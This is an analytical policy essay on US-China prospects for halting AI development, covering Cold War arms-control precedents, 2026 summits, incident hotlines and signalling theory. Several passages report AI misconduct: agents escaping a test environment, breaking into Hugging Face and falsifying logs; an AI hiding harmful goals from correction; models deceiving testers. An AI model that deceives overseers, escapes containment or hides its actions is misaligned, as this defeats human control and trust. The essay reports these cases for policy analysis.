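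The other explanation is that the treaty suited Moscow. Adler acknowledges that Soviet leaders thought the Americans had a strong edge in technology, expected missiles with multiple warheads, and wanted a treaty to preserve their recently won parity. They also hoped for better relations with the West and for savings to spend on the civilian economy. *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI?*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues more bluntly that Moscow almost surely signed to stall a technologically superior American programme.

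These accounts partly conflict, because Soviet leaders would have had less reason to stall American missile defence if they had fully accepted that such systems were futile. They might still have feared the arms race it would provoke, or been unsure whether it would work.

The surviving testimony doesn't settle how much the scientists mattered. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a 1972 Soviet assessment in which Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. But he had led the Soviet side at the Moscow meeting and had reason to stress its importance. Evangelista also thinks the scientists mattered, but he lists parity, the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War among the other causes.

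National interests seem to explain the treaty's timing better than the scientists' ideas do. The scientists had been making their case since 1964, but the two sides signed only after the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles and the United States had a defence programme to trade away. The scientists' ideas better explain the treaty's terms, because a government that wanted only parity or savings could have sought them in many ways and would not normally choose to leave most of its own cities undefended.

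*The Purposes of Arms Control* suggests that a treaty can succeed without settling such disputes, because its supporters can want it for different reasons. The Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage through the same agreement. Similarly, China might accept a halt without sharing all of American researchers' beliefs about superintelligence, provided it saw enough danger to prefer a halt to a race.

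The precedent is an easier case than AI. By 1967 Kosygin already accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy his country, and the dispute was over whether defences against them would make that more likely. With AI, the leading country has to establish the danger itself as well. Evangelista also notes that the Soviet economy was smaller than America's and began to decline relative to it in the 1970s, whereas China's has been growing relative to America's. Soviet leaders respected their scientists and gave them privileged access, and he leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the same respect and access.

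### What Beijing fears

Chinese leaders worry about AI, but mostly about its effects on politics and society. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that they don't want it to produce deepfakes of political leaders or say the wrong things about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square protests. They also worry about children's safety, emotional dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Chinese rules reflect these fears by requiring companies to register most new public models and put them through government tests, label AI-generated content, and limit how human a chatbot can seem.

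Human extinction has no comparable place in Chinese policy. Chan attributes this mainly to different expectations about timing. The leading American companies are trying to use AI to build better AI, and they think this could soon speed up development beyond human control. Chinese companies are trying this too, but they have less compute and are progressing more slowly, so they expect such a speed-up to be a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on securing supplies and spreading the use of AI. Some Chinese researchers, such as DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu, expect faster progress.

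Chinese documents have nevertheless moved closer to the concerns of American researchers. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages. They left out international declarations to see what each country tells its own people. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on users knowing too little about how a system works. One Chinese safety standard, for example, requires developers to disclose certain information about their models.

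That overlap would do little to support a halt, because a government can want transparent and reliable AI while building it as fast as possible. Siddiqui and colleagues also collected their documents in April 2024, two years before the events that brought more extreme risks to officials' attention.

A more relevant document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, was available by September 2026. Its listed dangers include AI that improves itself, deceives the people testing it, or breaks out of a test environment. These are largely the same dangers that lead some Americans to call for a halt. The framework even asks developers to check safety during training.

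The framework is only guidance, however. Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules for generative AI cover training data and algorithms, and that regulators may inspect both. But those rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so a company could develop a dangerous model for internal use without triggering them. Outside evaluators also have no continuing legal right to examine a model while a laboratory is training it.

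The Chinese government accepts in writing that AI could escape control, but does not treat this as urgent. Further argument that it could happen would probably achieve little. Evidence that a Chinese laboratory could lose control of its AI within a few years would address the disagreement more directly.

### What two shocks changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call this the turning point in the push to restart official talks between the two countries, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A later warning from China's minister of state security showed that senior Chinese officials understood what such a model could do to their own networks.

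But Beijing learned more from the announcement about American power than about a shared danger. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to strengthen their defences, and none of them was Chinese. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese experts could not test the model themselves, and they could see that their rivals had a head start in using it.

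Washington also reacted by restricting access. In June it ordered Anthropic to limit foreign use of its newest models, although it later lifted the order for the version with stronger safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of AI development, found this encouraging. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he points out that the same administration had previously treated almost any regulation of AI as bad. The response to Mythos showed that a government can change course quickly, but the aim was to keep the technology from others, and its development did not stop.

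The second shock more closely resembled the danger a halt is meant to prevent. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the company. Chinese state media covered the incident widely, according to Chan. President Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" the same month, and a senior official at China's internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American breakouts.

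The Hugging Face incident was persuasive partly because it embarrassed an American company, so Washington is unlikely to have staged it to slow China down. But a Chinese official could still conclude that American laboratories are careless and that Chinese ones would do better. An escape by a Chinese model, or an American model's attack on a Chinese company, would be harder to dismiss.

China has had a smaller scare of its own. An American security company used AI to develop an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. The company did not release it. The tool showed that Chinese systems were vulnerable, which gave Beijing a reason to improve its defences. But people had directed the AI throughout, so the episode was not evidence of whether people can control AI.

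### Warnings that come too late

A bad enough incident could convince both governments. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which people act out an AI race, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that American and Chinese players have agreed to a joint shutdown in many of them, though not most. They usually agreed too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI had escaped control.

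War games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The players know the scenario is about dangerous AI, and the people running the games already think a catastrophe is likely. A real president would also face companies, voters and intelligence agencies that a game can only imitate. Still, the results fit the assurance game, in which a shared shock can lead rivals to stop racing and halt. Kokotajlo gives the example of the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which seemed impossible until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

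The most convincing event may be one that nobody can reverse, and smaller warnings might not come before it. Kokotajlo points out that a capable AI with harmful goals might recognise that people would correct it, and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. Governments that wait for an unmistakable incident are relying on the AI to fail visibly while they can still stop it.

### Evidence a rival can check for itself

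Researchers can deliberately look for the same failures before an accident reveals them. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that American and Chinese technical experts exchange methods for testing models and reducing the risks the tests find. The exchange would cover cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither government would have to give anything up in return for the other's information.

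Such exchanges would help persuade the Chinese government because a Chinese laboratory could run an American test on a Chinese model. If the model deceived its testers, American motives would no longer matter much. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so researchers in both countries can test the same system.

This method may fail because public Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger systems. If Chinese researchers repeated a test on a weaker model and found nothing, they might reasonably conclude that the Americans had exaggerated the danger. Experts from the two countries could avoid this by agreeing on what result would count as alarming and then testing an advanced American model together. But MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access to the latest American models is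 politically impossible in Washington for now, and they would keep it off the agenda.

Who presents the evidence and who hears it also matter. At Glassboro, a defence secretary tried to explain weapons theory to a premier over lunch. At official AI talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. If Chinese scientists saw the evidence, they could later explain it to their own government and answer objections that a diplomat could not.

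Scientists from China and the West already meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing, they agreed a statement that AI should not, among other things, copy itself without human approval or deceive regulators. Siddiqui and colleagues describe these meetings as a kind of unofficial diplomacy that can prepare the ground for governments. Framework 3.0 also mentions deception, but this does not prove that the scientists are the reason.

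Contact of this kind was rare during the Cold War, and Evangelista notes that Chinese and American experts now meet much more often, so any one meeting is less special. Many of China's best AI researchers also work for companies trying to catch up with American rivals. They understand the technology, but officials may wonder about their motives, as they do about Anthropic's. Academics and government testers may be more credible when they argue for restraint, even if they know less about the newest models.

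### When proof of danger is also proof of power

Evidence that AI is dangerous can make a rival want it more. An American AI that can break into well-protected networks is a threat to China, but China could use the same capability as a weapon. The Chinese military took an interest even in AlphaGo, which could only play a board game.

The game theory example above shows how this could undo the effect of a warning. In that example, winning was worth 100, a catastrophe −100 and a joint halt 60. A state whose rival had halted would prefer to halt too if racing alone carried more than a 20% chance of catastrophe. Now suppose a demonstration convinces the state that winning is worth 150. Racing alone is then worth 150 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, or 150 − 250q, where q is the chance of catastrophe. This is less than the 60 from a joint halt only if q is more than 36%.

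If the demonstration also raised the state's estimate of q from 25% to 30%, the state would be more frightened but also more willing to race. Before the demonstration, racing alone was worth 50 to the state, less than the 60 from a joint halt. Afterwards, racing alone would be worth 75.

Evidence is therefore more likely to help if it mainly shows that AI is hard to control, rather than that it is powerful. Mythos mainly demonstrated a useful military ability. The Hugging Face intrusion also demonstrated skill, but most strikingly, the models used that skill in a way OpenAI had not intended. The safest demonstration would use a model with no impressive new abilities and show that its makers could not control it, since a general has little use for a weapon that might ignore orders. Kokotajlo similarly contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to go off by accident. He thinks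 that under current conditions, AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers.

Evidence of power may occasionally help. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side. If they came to believe that the United States would reach superintelligence first and that they could not catch up, they might want an agreement even if they did not fear loss of control. But a government that still saw a chance of winning would have a strong reason to speed up. Chan reports that Chinese companies are already trying to move faster to close the gap.

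RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) begins with a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology: permissive action links, which are locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Earlier contact between experts made the cooperation easier, and a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

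American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could raise the overall risk. Safer AI could have the same effect, because a military that trusted its AI more would use it in more dangerous places.

AI safety methods are also harder to separate from the technology they protect. RAND gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make it follow democratic values or the Communist Party's. A test that measures whether a model can help with hacking could also help train it to hack. Research into how models work inside, done largely for safety, has sometimes suggested more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips.

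RAND therefore prefers to begin with subjects that reveal little about how to build better AI. American and Chinese experts could discuss how they manage risk, which abilities should trigger extra precautions, and how companies should report accidents. The United States might learn from these exchanges, since all of China's AI regulations as of January 2025 required some form of incident reporting. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American safety techniques eventually, but it argues that even a lead of months could matter if progress became much faster.

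A cautious conversation about reporting rules can build the relationships that helped with nuclear locks, but it would give a sceptical government little evidence to change its estimate of the danger. MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange of testing methods would provide more, at a greater risk of helping Chinese developers. A middle course would be to share tests of whether people can control a model, such as whether it hides its behaviour from testers, and to withhold tests that teach a model to attack. Chinese developers could still learn something useful from the shared tests, but these tests address the danger that Beijing has already put in writing and does not yet treat as urgent.

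## What have the United States and China agreed about the dangers of AI?

The United States and China have acknowledged in general terms that AI carries risks, and they have promised each other a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They have also agreed to keep people in charge of some military decisions, which restricts how they use AI but not how capable it becomes. They have not agreed to limit AI development, which a halt or slowdown would require.

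### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

The two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi at Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The meeting led to official talks in Switzerland.

Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and disappointed the Americans, who had wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed this concern as academic. The delegation quickly turned the conversation to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

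Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, because when the United States asked to discuss the risks of AI in general, it was already using its chip rules to hold back Chinese AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, is more suspicious of China's position. He doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks, and thinks it is behind because it lacks compute, not because it has chosen a different path.

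In November 2024, in Peru, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The agreement was a real restriction, but it probably required little sacrifice, since neither country had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. It also did not limit which AI models either country could train.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found it uninterested. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that by September 2026 the two governments had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI.

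### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 revived American interest. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly discussed setting up the emergency channel after all. A senior American official told reporters that the two countries should have one. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

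On 19 May a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said Presidents Trump and Xi had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", but gave no date for the talks. The American government had issued no similar statement by the following week, when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke instead of a "protocol" of best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander thought this outcome was significant and had received too little attention. But such a protocol would not require either government to restrain itself. The American trade representative said that chip controls, which the Chinese had raised in Geneva, did not come up.

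After the summit, trade negotiators on both sides took over the AI talks, according to a Reuters report cited in a Fudan University analysis of the summit. These officials already meet often, so their channel is more stable than a new one would be. The arrangement also makes any discussion of AI safety likely to become part of a bargain over chips and tariffs.

### Washington, September 2026

Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of the planned talks broke in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage in AI. Meanwhile, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Xiao noted in early September that Beijing had still not published an agenda or any specific aims, which left the United States to propose most of the topics.

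Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first under Trump. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

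On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that both he and China wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control".

The written outcome was more definite than either man's remarks. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, and the two countries would also set up a communication channel for incidents. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) listed the same commitments from China's own release. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

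This is the clearest commitment in the record because both governments published it in nearly the same terms. However, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese release still called it artificial intelligence.

On the day both governments published these outcomes, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two days earlier he had said that China, like him, wanted to leave things as they were. China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

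Trump said China wanted to talk because it was losing, and Chinese commentators had said the same of America in July. A government that believes this about its rival will expect the talks to be little more than an attempt to slow it down.

### What the incident channel would have to do

The September texts do not define an incident or specify who should answer the phone. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also include deliberate attacks that use AI. She would want both presidents told quickly if an incident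 involved nuclear command systems.

Neither government can report AI incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo says each would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and employ technical staff to run the channel. Xiao says a related problem is that companies and universities have most of the expertise, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. She would start with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build from there.

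Even a working channel might not convince the country at the other end. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power network during a test, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe a country that also hacks China on purpose. Trump acknowledged such hacking in May, when he said of cyberattacks that "what they do, we do too".

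Technical records might support Washington's account, but only if they were accurate. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. A government that relied on falsified logs could pass on a false account in good faith. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but he says it is unclear how either country would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

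The channel could still help persuade a rival of the danger, because a government's embarrassing admission about its own laboratories is easier to believe than a general warning. Regular reports of this kind might gradually bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. But embarrassment also gives governments a reason to keep quiet, and the September announcements include no requirement that either country report anything.

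### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out his expectations for the next round on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods would have gone further than anything in the September texts, and could have given Chinese officials evidence they could check for themselves.

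Six days later, and three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So the official leading the AI dialogue also ran a department that was tightening the controls China most wanted loosened. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

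Xi said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent announced the most specific result on American television the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

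This understanding covers much more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but its status is uncertain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The two governments have not said which operations count as major, how much a person must do to be "involved", or how either country would check compliance. An officer who approves a machine's recommendations in a few seconds might satisfy Bessent's wording.

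*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He did not say what the guardrails were. At the same press conference he repeated that whoever won the AI race would win.

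The dialogue promised for November may not have taken place. Bessent and He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at Shenzhen, and the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. The presidents expected to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

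### Agreement on risk, but on which risk?

The written commitment to discuss "risks and benefits" does not name any risks, and the two governments have emphasised different ones. In 2026 Xi repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, a change from his delegation's attitude in Geneva. Bessent has talked about non-state actors and, after Shenzhen, about "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. He said the best defence against those models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

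Two governments can sign the same statement about AI risk while each is thinking only of the other's AI, and such a statement gives neither a reason to halt its own project. Xi has come closer to saying that a country could lose control of its own systems, but the two governments have not said so in a joint text.

Chinese specialists who want more cooperation on safety have also rejected a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", but he accepted that governments might restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace of development, but he supported mandatory incident reporting and called on the American and Chinese governments to agree on what counts as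 an AI accident. Neither man speaks for the Chinese government, but their position suggests that a limit on one dangerous kind of system would be easier to discuss than a limit on AI progress in general.

### A foundation or a ceiling?

Some experts think these modest agreements could lead to larger ones. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a small agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic first goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The usual reasoning behind confidence-building is that officials who have kept small promises to each other have more reason to trust larger ones.

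Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. McGuire agrees with the optimists that dialogue can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks, but he expects less to follow than they do.

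Washington's view of its earlier agreements with China also makes a larger one less likely. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now believes the agreements on China's entry to the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity under President Obama put American companies at a disadvantage. Chan told The Straits Times that anything like an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that America is ahead. That confidence may not last, since Trump has put the lead at one to two years, but it is six to nine months by most measurements of public models.

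So far the record fits McGuire's view better. Before Shenzhen, VOA reported that a simple exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and risks would show that both countries were serious. There has been no public sign that even this exchange took place. Earlier agreements have not made later ones easier, either. The nuclear understanding of 2024 led to nothing for a year and a half, until Mythos alarmed both governments and they returned to the subject within weeks.

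The two governments seem to have responded more to shocks than to accumulated trust. If that continues, the next serious incident could lead to an agreement that neither government would consider today. It could also lead to a confrontation, especially if one country's AI attacked the other's networks before officials had agreed on whom to call.

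## How can a state show that its offer to halt is not a trick?

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies called for slower AI development, and Chinese state media concluded that they wanted to hold China back. This reaction is the best evidence so far of how Beijing might read a call for restraint from the country leading in AI, although no government had made an offer and the executives proposed a slowdown rather than a halt.

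### The slowdown call and the Chinese reply

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, and thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing does not mean halting model training.

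In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected these and related measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years, a line that Global Times highlighted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

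China Daily replied in a 14 September editorial that the three companies' stance was a "coordinated play" to "blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors keen on American AI, Tom's Hardware reported. The editorial also compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A foreign ministry spokesman responded to the executives by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

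On the same day, China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which warned about AI improving itself, one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down. China Daily also supported cooperation between the two countries on dangers neither could manage alone. The dispute was therefore more about American motives and terms than about whether the danger existed.

Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, responded in two articles. The "Cold War playbook" accusation comes from an editorial that also circulated on WeChat. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the editorial argued that Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown only once the gap had grown. As evidence, it cited the ban on selling chips and chipmaking equipment, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security against the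 theft of model weights (the internal numbers that make a model work). It also argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) carried the same accusation in English.

The other article was a news report that quoted Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called the proposals "hostile" and contradictory, because Amodei wanted China's cooperation and also wanted to slow it down. Stan appears to be mistaken in adding that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America sought "technological hegemony". Global Times dates the ministry's remarks to a few days before the essay and describes them as an answer to American accusations of distillation. The government's reply to Amodei seems to have been the foreign ministry's short statement.

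Chinese distrust predates the essay. Months earlier, Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing sees American limits as "a trap". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Amodei's company, Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should stop making it easier for China to catch up. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked that paper three months before the slowdown call. So Chinese readers already knew Anthropic as a company that wanted to hold China back.

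The tone had softened slightly by 23 September, the day before Xi met Trump in Washington. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) still rejected the American executives' remedy in its headline, but it called their appeal a rare display of unity and said the real question was how to develop and govern AI effectively.

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, raised a more general objection in comments to Global Times. He said that when people believe a technology will decide national security and the future of civilisation, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry. If Liu is right, a company could profit from warning about AI even if it did not believe the warning. Washington would face the same suspicion if it proposed a halt.

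### Who pays for the promise

A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose more than it gained by doing it. The size of the loss matters less than which kind of state would bear it.

If a cheat gains more than a sincere state from being believed, it will accept any upfront loss that a sincere state would. Suppose a sincere state gains 20 if its rival believes its offer, because both then halt, while a cheat gains 50, because its rival halts and it secretly continues. If a gesture of good faith means giving up 15 in advance, a sincere state still comes out 5 ahead and a cheat 35 ahead. Both would make the gesture, so the rival learns nothing from it. If it means giving up 30, only a cheat would make it, so the rival should trust the state less after seeing it.

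A penalty of 60 for breaking the promise has the opposite effect, because it leaves only a sincere state with a reason to make the promise. A sincere state never incurs the penalty and keeps its gain of 20. A state that makes the promise and breaks it gains 50 but loses 60, so it ends up 10 worse off.

The political scientist James Fearon analysed upfront and conditional costs in 1997, calling them sunk costs and tied hands. In 2021 Kai Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs. The table applies all four to an offer to halt AI.

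| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Sincere state's result | Cheat's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost of 15 | Now, whatever it does later | Compensating companies for cancelled training runs | 5 | 35 |
| Instalment cost of 3 a year for five years | Later, whatever it does | Funding an international institute for AI safety | 5 | 35 |
| Tied hands, with a penalty of 60 | Only if it breaks its promise | A public promise with sanctions for breaking it | 20 | −10 |
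| Reducible cost of 60 | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving chips with a neutral country as a deposit | 20 | −10 |

Real acts often combine several kinds of cost. Fearon's example is a state that mobilises troops in a crisis, which uses up money at once and, by putting troops in place, also changes what the state stands to gain from fighting. Quek's example of an instalment cost is the upkeep of a nuclear base in another country. His example of a reducible cost is building bomb shelters, which are expensive now but reduce a country's losses if it goes to war.

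Penalties work only if someone discovers the cheating. If a state would gain 50 by cheating and the penalty is 60, the chance of being caught must exceed 83% to deter it. If that chance is only 50%, the penalty must exceed 100. But a larger penalty also does more harm to a sincere state, which the other side may falsely accuse. With a penalty of 100, a sincere state that gains 20 from the agreement should refuse to sign if it sees more than a 20% chance of being wrongly penalized.

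### A promise not to abuse a lead

*Demonstrating Restraint*, a February 2026 paper by Patell and Guest, applies this theory to a different promise. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very advanced AI to threaten their survival, even if the AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They want to keep a frightened rival from attacking first.

In the formal model, the rival decides whether to start a preventive war after seeing America's signal. Upfront costs fail for the reason given above: an aggressive America gains more from avoiding the war than a restrained one does, because it can dominate everyone afterwards. A penalty for breaking the promise of restraint can work. Suppose America would lose 30 from the war, gain 50 from abusing its lead, and face a penalty of 60 for doing so. An aggressive government would promise restraint to avoid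 the war, then keep its word because the penalty exceeds the gain. The rival still wouldn't know which kind of government it faced, but it would be safe from either.

The penalty would reveal the aggressor only if it were at least 80 and the aggressor preferred an immediate war to leaving its advantage unused. A state in second place does not need the penalty to reveal an aggressor. It can accept a leader who would like to cheat, as long as the leader would not gain by cheating.

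Patell and Guest see two obstacles to making cheating unprofitable. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty which looks severe today may mean little to a country that advanced AI has made far richer and stronger. A penalty of 60 outweighs a prize of 50 for cheating, but it barely matters if the prize grows to 500. The second is that reputation may stop mattering. Foreign governments punish a liar by refusing later deals, but a dominant country may not need those deals. At home, American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

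Their other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change. A new president may not share the last one's views, and the same president may become more ambitious when dominance is within reach. Suppose Beijing is 90% sure that the current president will keep a promise, and thinks each successor has a 70% chance of doing so. It would then see only a 44% chance that the promise survives two changes of president. A formal treaty would not remove the problem, as the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty showed.

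A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making the abuse impossible. The United States could build AI without the abilities needed to dominate other states, such as designing a new superweapon, or AI that refused to use those abilities no matter who gave the order. Patell and Guest describe serious difficulties with these approaches. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A system built without the dangerous abilities might still make scientific discoveries that lead to weapons, or help build a successor with no such limits. A rival would also have to believe that the systems it knew about were safe and that there were no others.

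In escrow, a form of reducible cost, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the state keeps its promise. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, the state could wait until then and break its promise the next day. To prevent this, Patell and Guest propose keeping American chips permanently in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips over the internet, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

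The deposit has to be large enough to still matter to its owner after AI has made the owner rich. Patell and Guest suggest including things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant America might also take the deposit back by force. But the host could destroy it as soon as an attack began, so an aggressor would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

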